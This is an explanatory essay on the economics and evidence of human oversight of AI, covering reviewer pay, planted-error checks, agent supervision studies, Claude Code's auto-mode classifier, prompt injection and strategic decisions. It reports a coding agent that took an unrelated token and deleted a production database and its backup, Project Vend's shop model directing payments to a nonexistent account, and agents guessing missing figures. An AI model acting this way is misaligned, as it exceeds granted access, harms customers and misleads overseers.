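Suppose an AI's output is wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses a level of effort, e, between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let e also be the probability that the reviewer detects and corrects an error, and let the effort cost the reviewer e²/2. The firm can't see effort, so it pays a reward, R, for each output that turns out to be correct. An output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so the reviewer's expected gain is

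**R·(1 − p·(1 − e)) − e²/2**

A little more effort raises expected pay at a rate of pR and raises the cost at a rate of e. The reviewer therefore chooses

**e = pR**

To keep e at 0.5, so that the reviewer catches half the errors, the firm must pay 5 per correct output if the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 if it errs 1% of the time, and 500 if it errs 0.1% of the time. A payment of only 0.125 per output would offset the reviewer's effort. Nearly all of the pay is for outputs that the AI would have got right anyway.

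The cost of each corrected error rises even faster as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 10%, the firm pays 4.75 per output on average and the reviewer corrects one output in 20, so each correction costs 95. Each correction costs nearly 10,000 at an error rate of 1%, and nearly a million at 0.1%.

Economists use "rent" to mean pay beyond what is needed to compensate someone for their effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm must pay a higher rent to prevent shirking.

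Yin and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's pay depends only on whether outputs are correct, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as errors become rare. This holds for bonuses based on random spot checks, comparisons with other reviewers' answers, and "gold questions", whose answers the firm already knows. These schemes all fail because the AI gets almost every checked item right, so a reviewer who never looks will pass almost every check.

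The required pay can grow much more slowly than in the simple case, however. Under the general result, the minimum pay for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk grows at least in line with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. That minimum triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, whereas a fixed reward per correct output has to rise a hundredfold.

The result also depends on two restrictions that a firm might avoid. One is that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. Suppose the firm pays a fixed fee of 0.375 per output and fines the reviewer 500 for each missed error. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5. The expected fine is 0.25 per output and the effort costs 0.125, so the fee just covers both. But a single missed error would cancel the fees for more than 1,300 outputs, and few employees would accept that. Dismissal can also serve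 as a fine, but the size of that penalty is limited.

The proof also assumes that the payment rule stays fixed as the AI improves. A firm could instead pay for error-free batches, and make the batches larger as errors become rarer. Suppose the AI makes one error per 1,000 outputs on average, and the reviewer earns 824 if a whole batch of 1,000 is correct. A reviewer who never looks has a 37% chance of earning the bonus, and one with an effort of 0.5 has a 61% chance. An effort of 0.5 is again the reviewer's best choice, and the firm pays only about 0.5 per output on average instead of 500. But the firm must find out whether all 1,000 outputs are correct, which is much of what it hired the reviewer to do. A large part of the reviewer's income would also depend on luck.

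### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose instead that the firm insert some wrong outputs, which they call sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

If a share s of the outputs are planted errors and the bonus is b, more effort raises expected pay at a rate of s·b, so the reviewer chooses

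**e = s·b**

If 5% of outputs contain planted errors and the bonus for catching one is 10, effort is again 0.5. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation, so the reviewer stays just as attentive as the AI improves. The expected bonus is 0.25 per output. The table compares the two schemes, leaving out the cost of preparing the planted errors.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output needed for e = 0.5 | Cost per real error corrected, accuracy pay | Cost per real error corrected, planted errors |
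|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| 1% | 50 | 9,950 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999,500 | 526 |

Planting errors is far cheaper, but the cost per real error still rises about tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, because even an attentive reviewer has fewer real errors to correct. Planted errors make it affordable to keep a reviewer alert, but the reviewer may still not be worth the money.

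The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell which errors are planted. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of the planted errors at a glance, corrects them and collects the bonuses. Only about 1% of the remaining outputs are planted errors, so the reviewer's effort in checking those outputs drops from 0.5 to about 0.1. The firm would then see the share of planted errors caught rise from 50% to 82%, even though the share of real errors caught had fallen to about 10%.

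Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that someone later corrected, because these look exactly like natural errors. But a better AI leaves fewer mistakes to reuse, and an old model's mistakes may not resemble a new one's. The firm can instead alter as many outputs as it likes, but these errors are harder to disguise. If the right markdown on a coat is 30%, a planted 31% is too close to count as an error, and a planted 90% is obvious without checking.

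They argue that planted errors needn't be perfect copies of real ones if finding an error takes much more work than fixing it. For example, a reviewer has to read a long report to find a wrong figure in it. The scheme also still works if reviewers have some idea which outputs are planted. If they think an ordinary output is 4% likely to be planted instead of 5%, their effort falls only from 0.5 to 0.4.

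Another assumption is that reviewers never spoil a correct output, so f is zero. The recruiters and the bail judges show that this is unrealistic, and bonuses for catching planted errors could lead reviewers to spoil more correct outputs. If each output is either "approve" or "reject", a reviewer can collect every bonus by reversing every output without reading it. To prevent this, the firm would also need to plant outputs that it knows are correct and deduct pay when the reviewer changes them.

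Planted errors also have to resemble the errors that matter most. A firm can plant only mistakes it already knows about, and reviewers will learn to look for those. A rare, very large loss may come from a mistake nobody at the firm has imagined, and a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that reviewers would catch such a mistake.

In tests on survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues estimated that their method, which also selects the items to send to a reviewer, cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70 to 80%. But the reviewers in these tests were simulated and assumed to respond to the bonus. The tests therefore support the statistical method, but they don't show whether real people would stay alert or how long they would take to recognise the planted errors.

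### A less reliable AI, or no reviewer

If a firm can pay only for accuracy, it may not want the best AI. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon find that a rational firm may delay adopting advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or drop the reviewer and accept occasional failures.

In the simple model, a firm can be better off with a less accurate AI. Suppose each uncaught error costs the firm 200. If the AI errs 10% of the time, a reward of 10 per correct output is enough to keep the reviewer fully attentive. The reviewer catches every error, and the firm's total cost is 10 per output. If the AI errs 7% of the time, full attention requires a reward of 14.3. Dropping the reviewer would cost 14 per output in errors, and the cheapest option, a partly attentive reviewer, costs 13.9.

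This example illustrates a problem with accuracy pay more than it supports buying a worse AI. It assumes that a fully attentive reviewer misses nothing, which was far from true of Dell'Acqua's recruiters. The firm also has no reason to prefer the worse AI if it can plant errors. If it plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays a bonus of 20, full attention costs it 1 per output with either AI.

The case for dropping the reviewer is stronger, because it holds even if planting works perfectly. If each error costs 200 and the AI errs less than 0.5% of the time, errors cost less than 1 per output on average, so full attention costs more than it could save. If each error costs 100,000, full attention remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.001%. A firm could sensibly stop reviewing its coat prices but keep reviewing its largest contracts, even if the AI is equally accurate at both.

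Bastani and Cachon also conclude that firms benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of outputs, but all its errors fall in an identifiable tenth of them, where its error rate is 10%. The firm can then pay a reviewer 5 per correct output on that tenth alone. The reviewer still catches half of all the errors, and the average cost falls from about 50 per output to less than 0.5. But the firm must be able to reliably identify the weak tenth in advance, and the Wharton summary describes modern AI tools as failing rarely but unpredictably.

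## How well do people supervise AI agents that carry out whole jobs?

So far, the overseer has judged one output at a time, such as a discount, an X-ray or a job application. An AI agent that builds a web page or reconciles a month's invoices takes dozens of actions, and a mistake in one can spoil those that follow. The supervisor has to choose which actions to check, and some mistakes cause harm before anyone checks them.

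Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a sense of the scale. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction from a user set off about 10 actions on average, and a typical session had about four instructions. Suppose, then, that a job takes 40 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that the whole job is right is

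**0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67**

If an agent has a 1% chance of error on each action and any error spoils the job, it has a 37% chance of getting a 100-action job right. To get a 40-action job right 95% of the time, it can make only about one error in 780 actions. Real agents often notice their own mistakes, for instance when a test fails, so the 1% should count only the errors an agent doesn't notice. A supervisor may well find those hard to notice too.

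Needless interventions also accumulate over a long job. A supervisor who reviews every action and wrongly stops 5% of the correct ones will interrupt a job of 40 correct actions twice on average.

### Errors in work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent through six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

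Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped, as beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that gap is probably the time needed to repair the defect. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily misjudge who was paying attention.

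A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after one that failed its checks. When a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. If the effect is real, a firm that plants errors to keep reviewers alert will have to plant them often.

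Dissanayake and colleagues designed their defects to be hard to see, whereas *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes that an agent made on its own. In the first of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets the user edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. They asked it to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list the tuna appetisers on a website, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

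People working with the agent got the pizza task right in eight of nine completed attempts, but got the aquarium savings wrong in 10 of 12. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the users noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

In the third study, 12 other people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. Half of the time they used the ordinary log, and the other half they used an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. They were right 77% of the time with the interface and 73% with the log, a difference that could easily be chance. They spotted wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point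 scale compared with 3.6 with the log.

The green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed, because they showed only that the agent believed it had met the requirement. Participants in the second study often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, but a log of an agent's steps doesn't reliably show what it failed to look for.

### Plans are easier to judge than actions

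Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions when the strategy was built around a plan, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Planning seems to have helped mainly by preventing problematic actions.

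Experienced developers already work partly this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, including 12 from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before giving an instruction, planned with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is a sensible way to save time if the tests are thorough, but it would have missed every hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

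Usage data from Claude Code show the same contrast between plans and actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take an individual action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are routine, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show poor supervision. But many users have stopped looking at individual requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

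To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one, though approving it did no harm. It then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible.

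| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

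If people also caught 13.6% of ordinary errors, requiring them to approve every action would raise the chance that a 40-action job is done correctly from 67% to only 71%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it sells the product and the change lets Claude run longer without a person. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone with a real database to lose might read more carefully. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many safe ones the testers or auto mode would have blocked. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. But users choose their own mode and may base that choice on the kind of work they're doing.

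The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) is more worried about prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. He wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

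### What people add to an agent's work

An agent may still do better with a person than without one. In a study by Shao and colleagues, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people and agents working together outperformed agents alone, even though communication broke down in 65% of the cases with real users. The tasks came from a research benchmark, so the study is only indirect evidence about paid work.

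People can also protect an agent from manipulative website designs. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. They sometimes avoided a trap without noticing it. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

Anthropic's session data come closer to paid work, though they compare users with more and less expertise, not agents with and without people. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Among sessions with similar kinds of work and estimated market value, 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users with intermediate or greater expertise. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never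 programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

The gap between novices and the rest suggests that the user's knowledge matters even when the agent does most of the work. The gap may overstate the effect, because AI classifiers inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert.

A shop's success is simpler to measure, by its profit. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. The model chose products and set prices, and people restocked the shelves. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee questioned its staff discount because nearly all its customers were staff. The model then announced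 an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Newer models had better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and weekly losses became rare. People still caught some mistakes. The model supported a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law prohibits onion futures. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed, the improvement in profit can't be credited to human correction. The first phase also suggests that telling an agent about a mistake is less effective than changing what it can do.

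### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, for IBM's magazine in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't work, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

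The agent searched for an access token (a digital key) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave it full control over PocketOS's account with its hosting provider, Railway. The agent deleted a storage volume that had the same name in the staging and production environments, and this also deleted the backup. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service to rental companies that had lost their reservation records.

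Crane was at his computer and watched it happen. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, lists four requirements for effective oversight of an agent: understanding the system, seeing what it does, having control over its actions and having time to intervene. Crane, an experienced developer, had at least some understanding of the system and could see at least some of what it did, but nine seconds was too short for him to use any control he had.

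A confirmation step before the deletion would have given him time. It would also have required little work if it applied only to irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's earlier study. At 30 seconds per check, checking only those would take about four minutes per 1,000 agent actions, compared with more than eight hours for checking them all.

It is less certain that Crane would have refused. If the request had shown only the volume's name, he couldn't have told from it that this was the production copy, and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous. He would have been much more likely to refuse if he had read "this will delete your customers' live data and the backup".

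Other protections would have worked without anyone paying attention. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it far less serious. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but nothing outside the agent enforced them.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. One lasted six hours and left shoppers unable to check out or see prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During an outage that month, more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed a software deployment (Fortune, 2026).

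The role of AI is disputed. The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

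According to Amazon, there was already a person between the AI and the website. The engineer could have rejected the AI's advice but apparently had no reason to doubt it. A second reviewer relying on the same wiki might have approved it too. Catching the error would have required someone who knew the wiki page was out of date, or a test of the change on a small part of the site. Amazon also said its systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting how far one change can spread would reduce the loss even if nobody spotted the error.

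It isn't clear how much Amazon changed its review rules. Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and says it updated its internal guidance. Extra approval would delay every change it covers, including the correct ones. Since Amazon hasn't published how many changes it makes or what the outages cost, outsiders can't tell whether the delay would be worthwhile.

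### Should people review actions or results?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way AI agents are now designed weakens the oversight they rely on. The person who wants the job finished is also expected to stop it when something looks wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and its repeated requests for permission make people stop paying attention. Over time, users may also lose the skills they need to judge the work, though the colonoscopy studies disagreed about this risk.

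The paper adds that poor oversight could affect how the AI is trained. If a developer treats approval as a sign of success, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which lead people to approve the next request even less carefully. The claim about approval requests fits Anthropic's data well. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in deployed agents.

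Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Dissanayake and colleagues' results partly support this, since people who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding defects. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept that better explanations are part of the solution but warn that they can increase misplaced trust, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface seems to have done.

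A different response is to have people review finished work instead of approving each action. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that approving every command holds up long or parallel sessions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree. Their proposals include "batch review", in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and the person then reviews all the changes together, but they would also require a check before consequential actions.

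When mistakes can be undone, the arithmetic favours reviewing results over approving each action. Suppose 67% of 40-action jobs end up right without review, and one review at the end catches and fixes 39% of the flawed ones, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed hidden defects. The share that end up right then rises to 80%. To match that by approving each action, the supervisor would have to catch 44% of the errors as they happened and stay that alert through all 40 requests.

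But a final review would have come too late for PocketOS. It also works only if the reviewer can tell a good result from a bad one. The aquarium savings were a single plausible number, and most users had no independent figure to compare it with. A person can set an independent standard by writing a test before the agent starts.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That would work best if people read a few important requests much more carefully than many trivial ones. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this directly, but its testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests.

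## Does human judgement improve AI's strategic decisions?

A board of directors already reads a few important requests and leaves the trivial ones to others. Suppose an AI recommends that the clothing chain open 40 shops in Spain, and the board has to decide. The chain sets thousands of prices a week but enters a new country perhaps once every five years. It won't know for years whether Spain was a good idea, and by then the exchange rate, fashions and the quality of the local manager will also have affected the result. The owners may also disagree about what the shops are for. If one wants growth and another wants dividends, they have no common measure for judging whether an override was right.

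The results of a strategic decision also depend on how rivals respond. Suppose a chain would earn 10 million a year in Spain if it entered alone, but lose 5 million a year if a competitor entered too. An AI that rates Spain as the best market may be right about each chain separately, but if both chains ask similar systems and follow the advice, both lose money. If one chain's manager overrules the AI and chooses Portugal, which is worth only 4 million, both chains are better off. That override would look like a mistake in a test that considered only one firm.

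### Too few decisions to learn from

Zalando could tell good overrides from bad ones because it had hundreds of thousands of products to experiment on. Suppose the clothing chain tries the same with strategy. It makes four large decisions a year, follows the AI on a random half of them, and lets its executives overrule the AI on the rest. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, it needs roughly this many decisions in each half:

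**n = 7.84·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without the executives. If the executives raise the success rate from 50% to 60%, which would be very valuable, n is about 384. The chain would need about 770 decisions, which would take more than 190 years. Even if the executives raised the success rate to 80%, the chain would need 18 years.

Even if a board accepted weaker evidence, ten years would give it 20 decisions in each half. If the executives were truly 10 points better, there would still be nearly a one-in-three chance that their half had done no better than the AI's. The calculation also assumes that results arrive immediately and that the AI stays the same. Developers release new models several times a year, so a ten-year record would mostly describe systems that nobody uses any more.

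Researchers get around this by collecting plans from many firms and asking people to judge them. This gives them enough cases, but they are then measuring people's opinions of the plans instead of the eventual profit.

### Plans that investors like

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten applications to a European startup accelerator, five accepted and five rejected. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan, including the solution and how to reach customers. They also had an AI correct the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar, so that clean writing alone wouldn't decide the result. Then 250 people with investing experience rated all ten businesses. For each business, they saw either the entrepreneur's plan or the AI's, chosen at random and unlabelled.

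The AI's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' plans. Raters recommended 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans for the accelerator, and the rate was 5 percentage points higher for the AI's plans. The AI's entire advantage in overall score came from the rejected applications, where its versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. For the accepted applications, the AI's plans and the entrepreneurs' plans scored the same.

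GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the experiment probably understates how well AI can now write a plan. But the experiment measured how the plans looked to investors, not whether the businesses would have made money. The entrepreneurs had also chosen the problem to solve, which may be the hardest part of a strategy.

Csaszar and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a business school's startup competition, each of which three to five investors had already judged. The AI's scores correlated at 0.52 with the investors' average, while individual investors' scores correlated with each other at only 0.25. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because an average of several judges' scores is less noisy than one judge's score. If two judges typically correlate at 0.25, one judge should correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four others, and the averages of two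 separate panels of four should correlate at about 0.57. The AI therefore agreed with the panel better than another investor would have, and almost as well as a second panel.

The AI and the investors agreed most on the financial plans (0.57) and least on how innovative the idea was (0.21), so either the AI or the investors judge innovation badly.

The quality of AI's strategic evaluations depends heavily on how a firm asks for them. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared how several AI models and human experts ranked business models, 60 written by AI in one study and 60 from a competition in the other. They varied the prompts and the role they asked each AI model to play. AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble the experts'. Combining evaluations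 cancels random errors but doesn't remove a bias that all the AI models share.

Because human judgement was the standard in both of these comparisons, neither could have found that AI judges plans *better* than people do.

### When owners choose which advice to follow

A trial in Kenya measured revenue and profit instead. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant built on GPT-4. Otis and colleagues found that the assistant had no detectable effect on average, but that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which advice they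 chose to follow.

The HBS AI Institute, which has revisited the trial, asks whether someone who gets five ideas from an AI and picks the wrong one is better off than with no AI. Suppose one of the five would raise profit by 20% and each of the others would lower it by 5%. An owner who can recognise the good idea gains 20%. One who picks at random gains nothing on average, and one who picks whichever idea is easiest to carry out may lose 5% every time.

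This seems to conflict with the accelerator experiment, in which AI improved the weakest plans most. But investors in that experiment rated each of the AI's plans as a whole, while the Kenyan owners chose which parts of the AI's advice to use. Entrepreneurs whose poor judgement leads to weak plans may also choose poor advice, so AI could improve their plans the most but their businesses the least. The Kenyan trial had no group in which the AI ran the business alone, so it doesn't show whether the owners' judgement improved on the AI's.

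In 2024, Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* on an experiment that put GPT-4o in charge of a simulated car company and compared it with 344 students and bank executives. GPT-4o beat the best of them on most measures, including profit. But a virtual board dismissed it sooner than the best students, because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand. It had optimised for the conditions it had seen so far, while those students had kept some flexibility. Among the strategy studies, this is the clearest hint that human judgement may help more to limit rare, large losses than to improve average results, though the experiment tested only shocks that the simulation's designers had thought of.

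An AI chief executive was also a poor check on another AI. In the second phase of Project Vend, a shop in Anthropic's office, Anthropic put an AI chief executive in charge of its AI shopkeeper. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both ran on Claude models, so they may well have shared a weakness for pleasing people.

### What happened to human-machine teams in chess

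Chess has the longest record of people making decisions with computers. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Using computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method for using a computer could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used one badly. For some years, this was the standard example of complementarity between humans and computers.

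The advantage faded during the 2010s as chess programs, known as engines, kept improving. Today a player who overrules a leading engine in a normal game usually makes a mistake. Teams of people and engines now compete mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. Nearly every top-level game there is now a draw, and a handful of wins can decide a world championship. The draws make it hard to measure what people add. If the engine's move already secures a draw and the opponent has an equally good engine, a person's better move may not change the result.

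The record fits the model of Amin and colleagues, in which a person assisted by AI continues to outperform the AI alone only while the person has enough information that the AI can't get. In chess, the player and the engine both have access to the full board position, so the player has no private information. Engines can also play millions of practice games under fixed rules, each with an undisputed result.

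Businesses mostly lack the conditions that helped chess engines overtake people. A chain that enters Spain, for example, can't replay the decision, a rival may do something that no rule lists, and the head of the Spanish business may know that a promising landlord is close to bankruptcy. Chess shows that a human contribution can disappear completely and fairly quickly, but it is a poor guide to when that will happen in business.

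### Prediction and theory

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that missing data doesn't fully explain the difference, because AI predicts from what people have already recorded, while strategy needs new theories of what causes what. In the 1890s, most of the evidence suggested that people couldn't build a heavier-than-air flying machine. The Wright brothers believed otherwise, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. Felin and Holweg suggest that a language model trained on the writings of Galileo's time would have repeated the claim that the sun goes round the earth.

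The argument matters for strategy because a plan that looks good on data that everyone has is unlikely to stay profitable. If the figures plainly favour Spain, rivals can see that too. A firm earns unusual profits when it believes something the available data don't yet support and turns out to be right.

Recent AI results refute the strongest version of this argument, that a system trained on past text can produce nothing fundamentally new. In November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with no existing proof for a model to copy. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and there is no comparable way to check a plan for Spain, so a narrower version of the argument could still hold for questions that can be settled only by acting and seeing what happens.

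Experimental research is a better test of that version. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI development. Each designed a series of experiments, which the same coding agent ran and reported on. The study measured how much computing time they needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. So AI can form and test ideas about causes, at least when each experiment produces results within hours. The models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have improved much more slowly.

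However, Sherburn supplied the problems, as the entrepreneurs did in the accelerator experiment. AI does less well when it has to choose the problems itself. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions researchers took but were much worse at matching their specific approaches. This comparison is a slightly odd test of originality, since a brilliant proposal that no human thought of would score badly. It shows that models and researchers choose differently, but it is only partial evidence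 that researchers choose better.

For the clothing chain, this evidence suggests a division of labour. An AI may already be better than the board at designing a cheap trial of the Spanish market, such as three temporary shops in different cities. It is less clear that the AI would have raised the question of whether the chain should sell coats in a warming climate. Strong benchmark results also do not translate directly into finished work. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

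### When the experts are the answer key

A board usually has to judge proposals before anyone has tried them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested AI on a similar task in August 2026. An AI wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, guessing will often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

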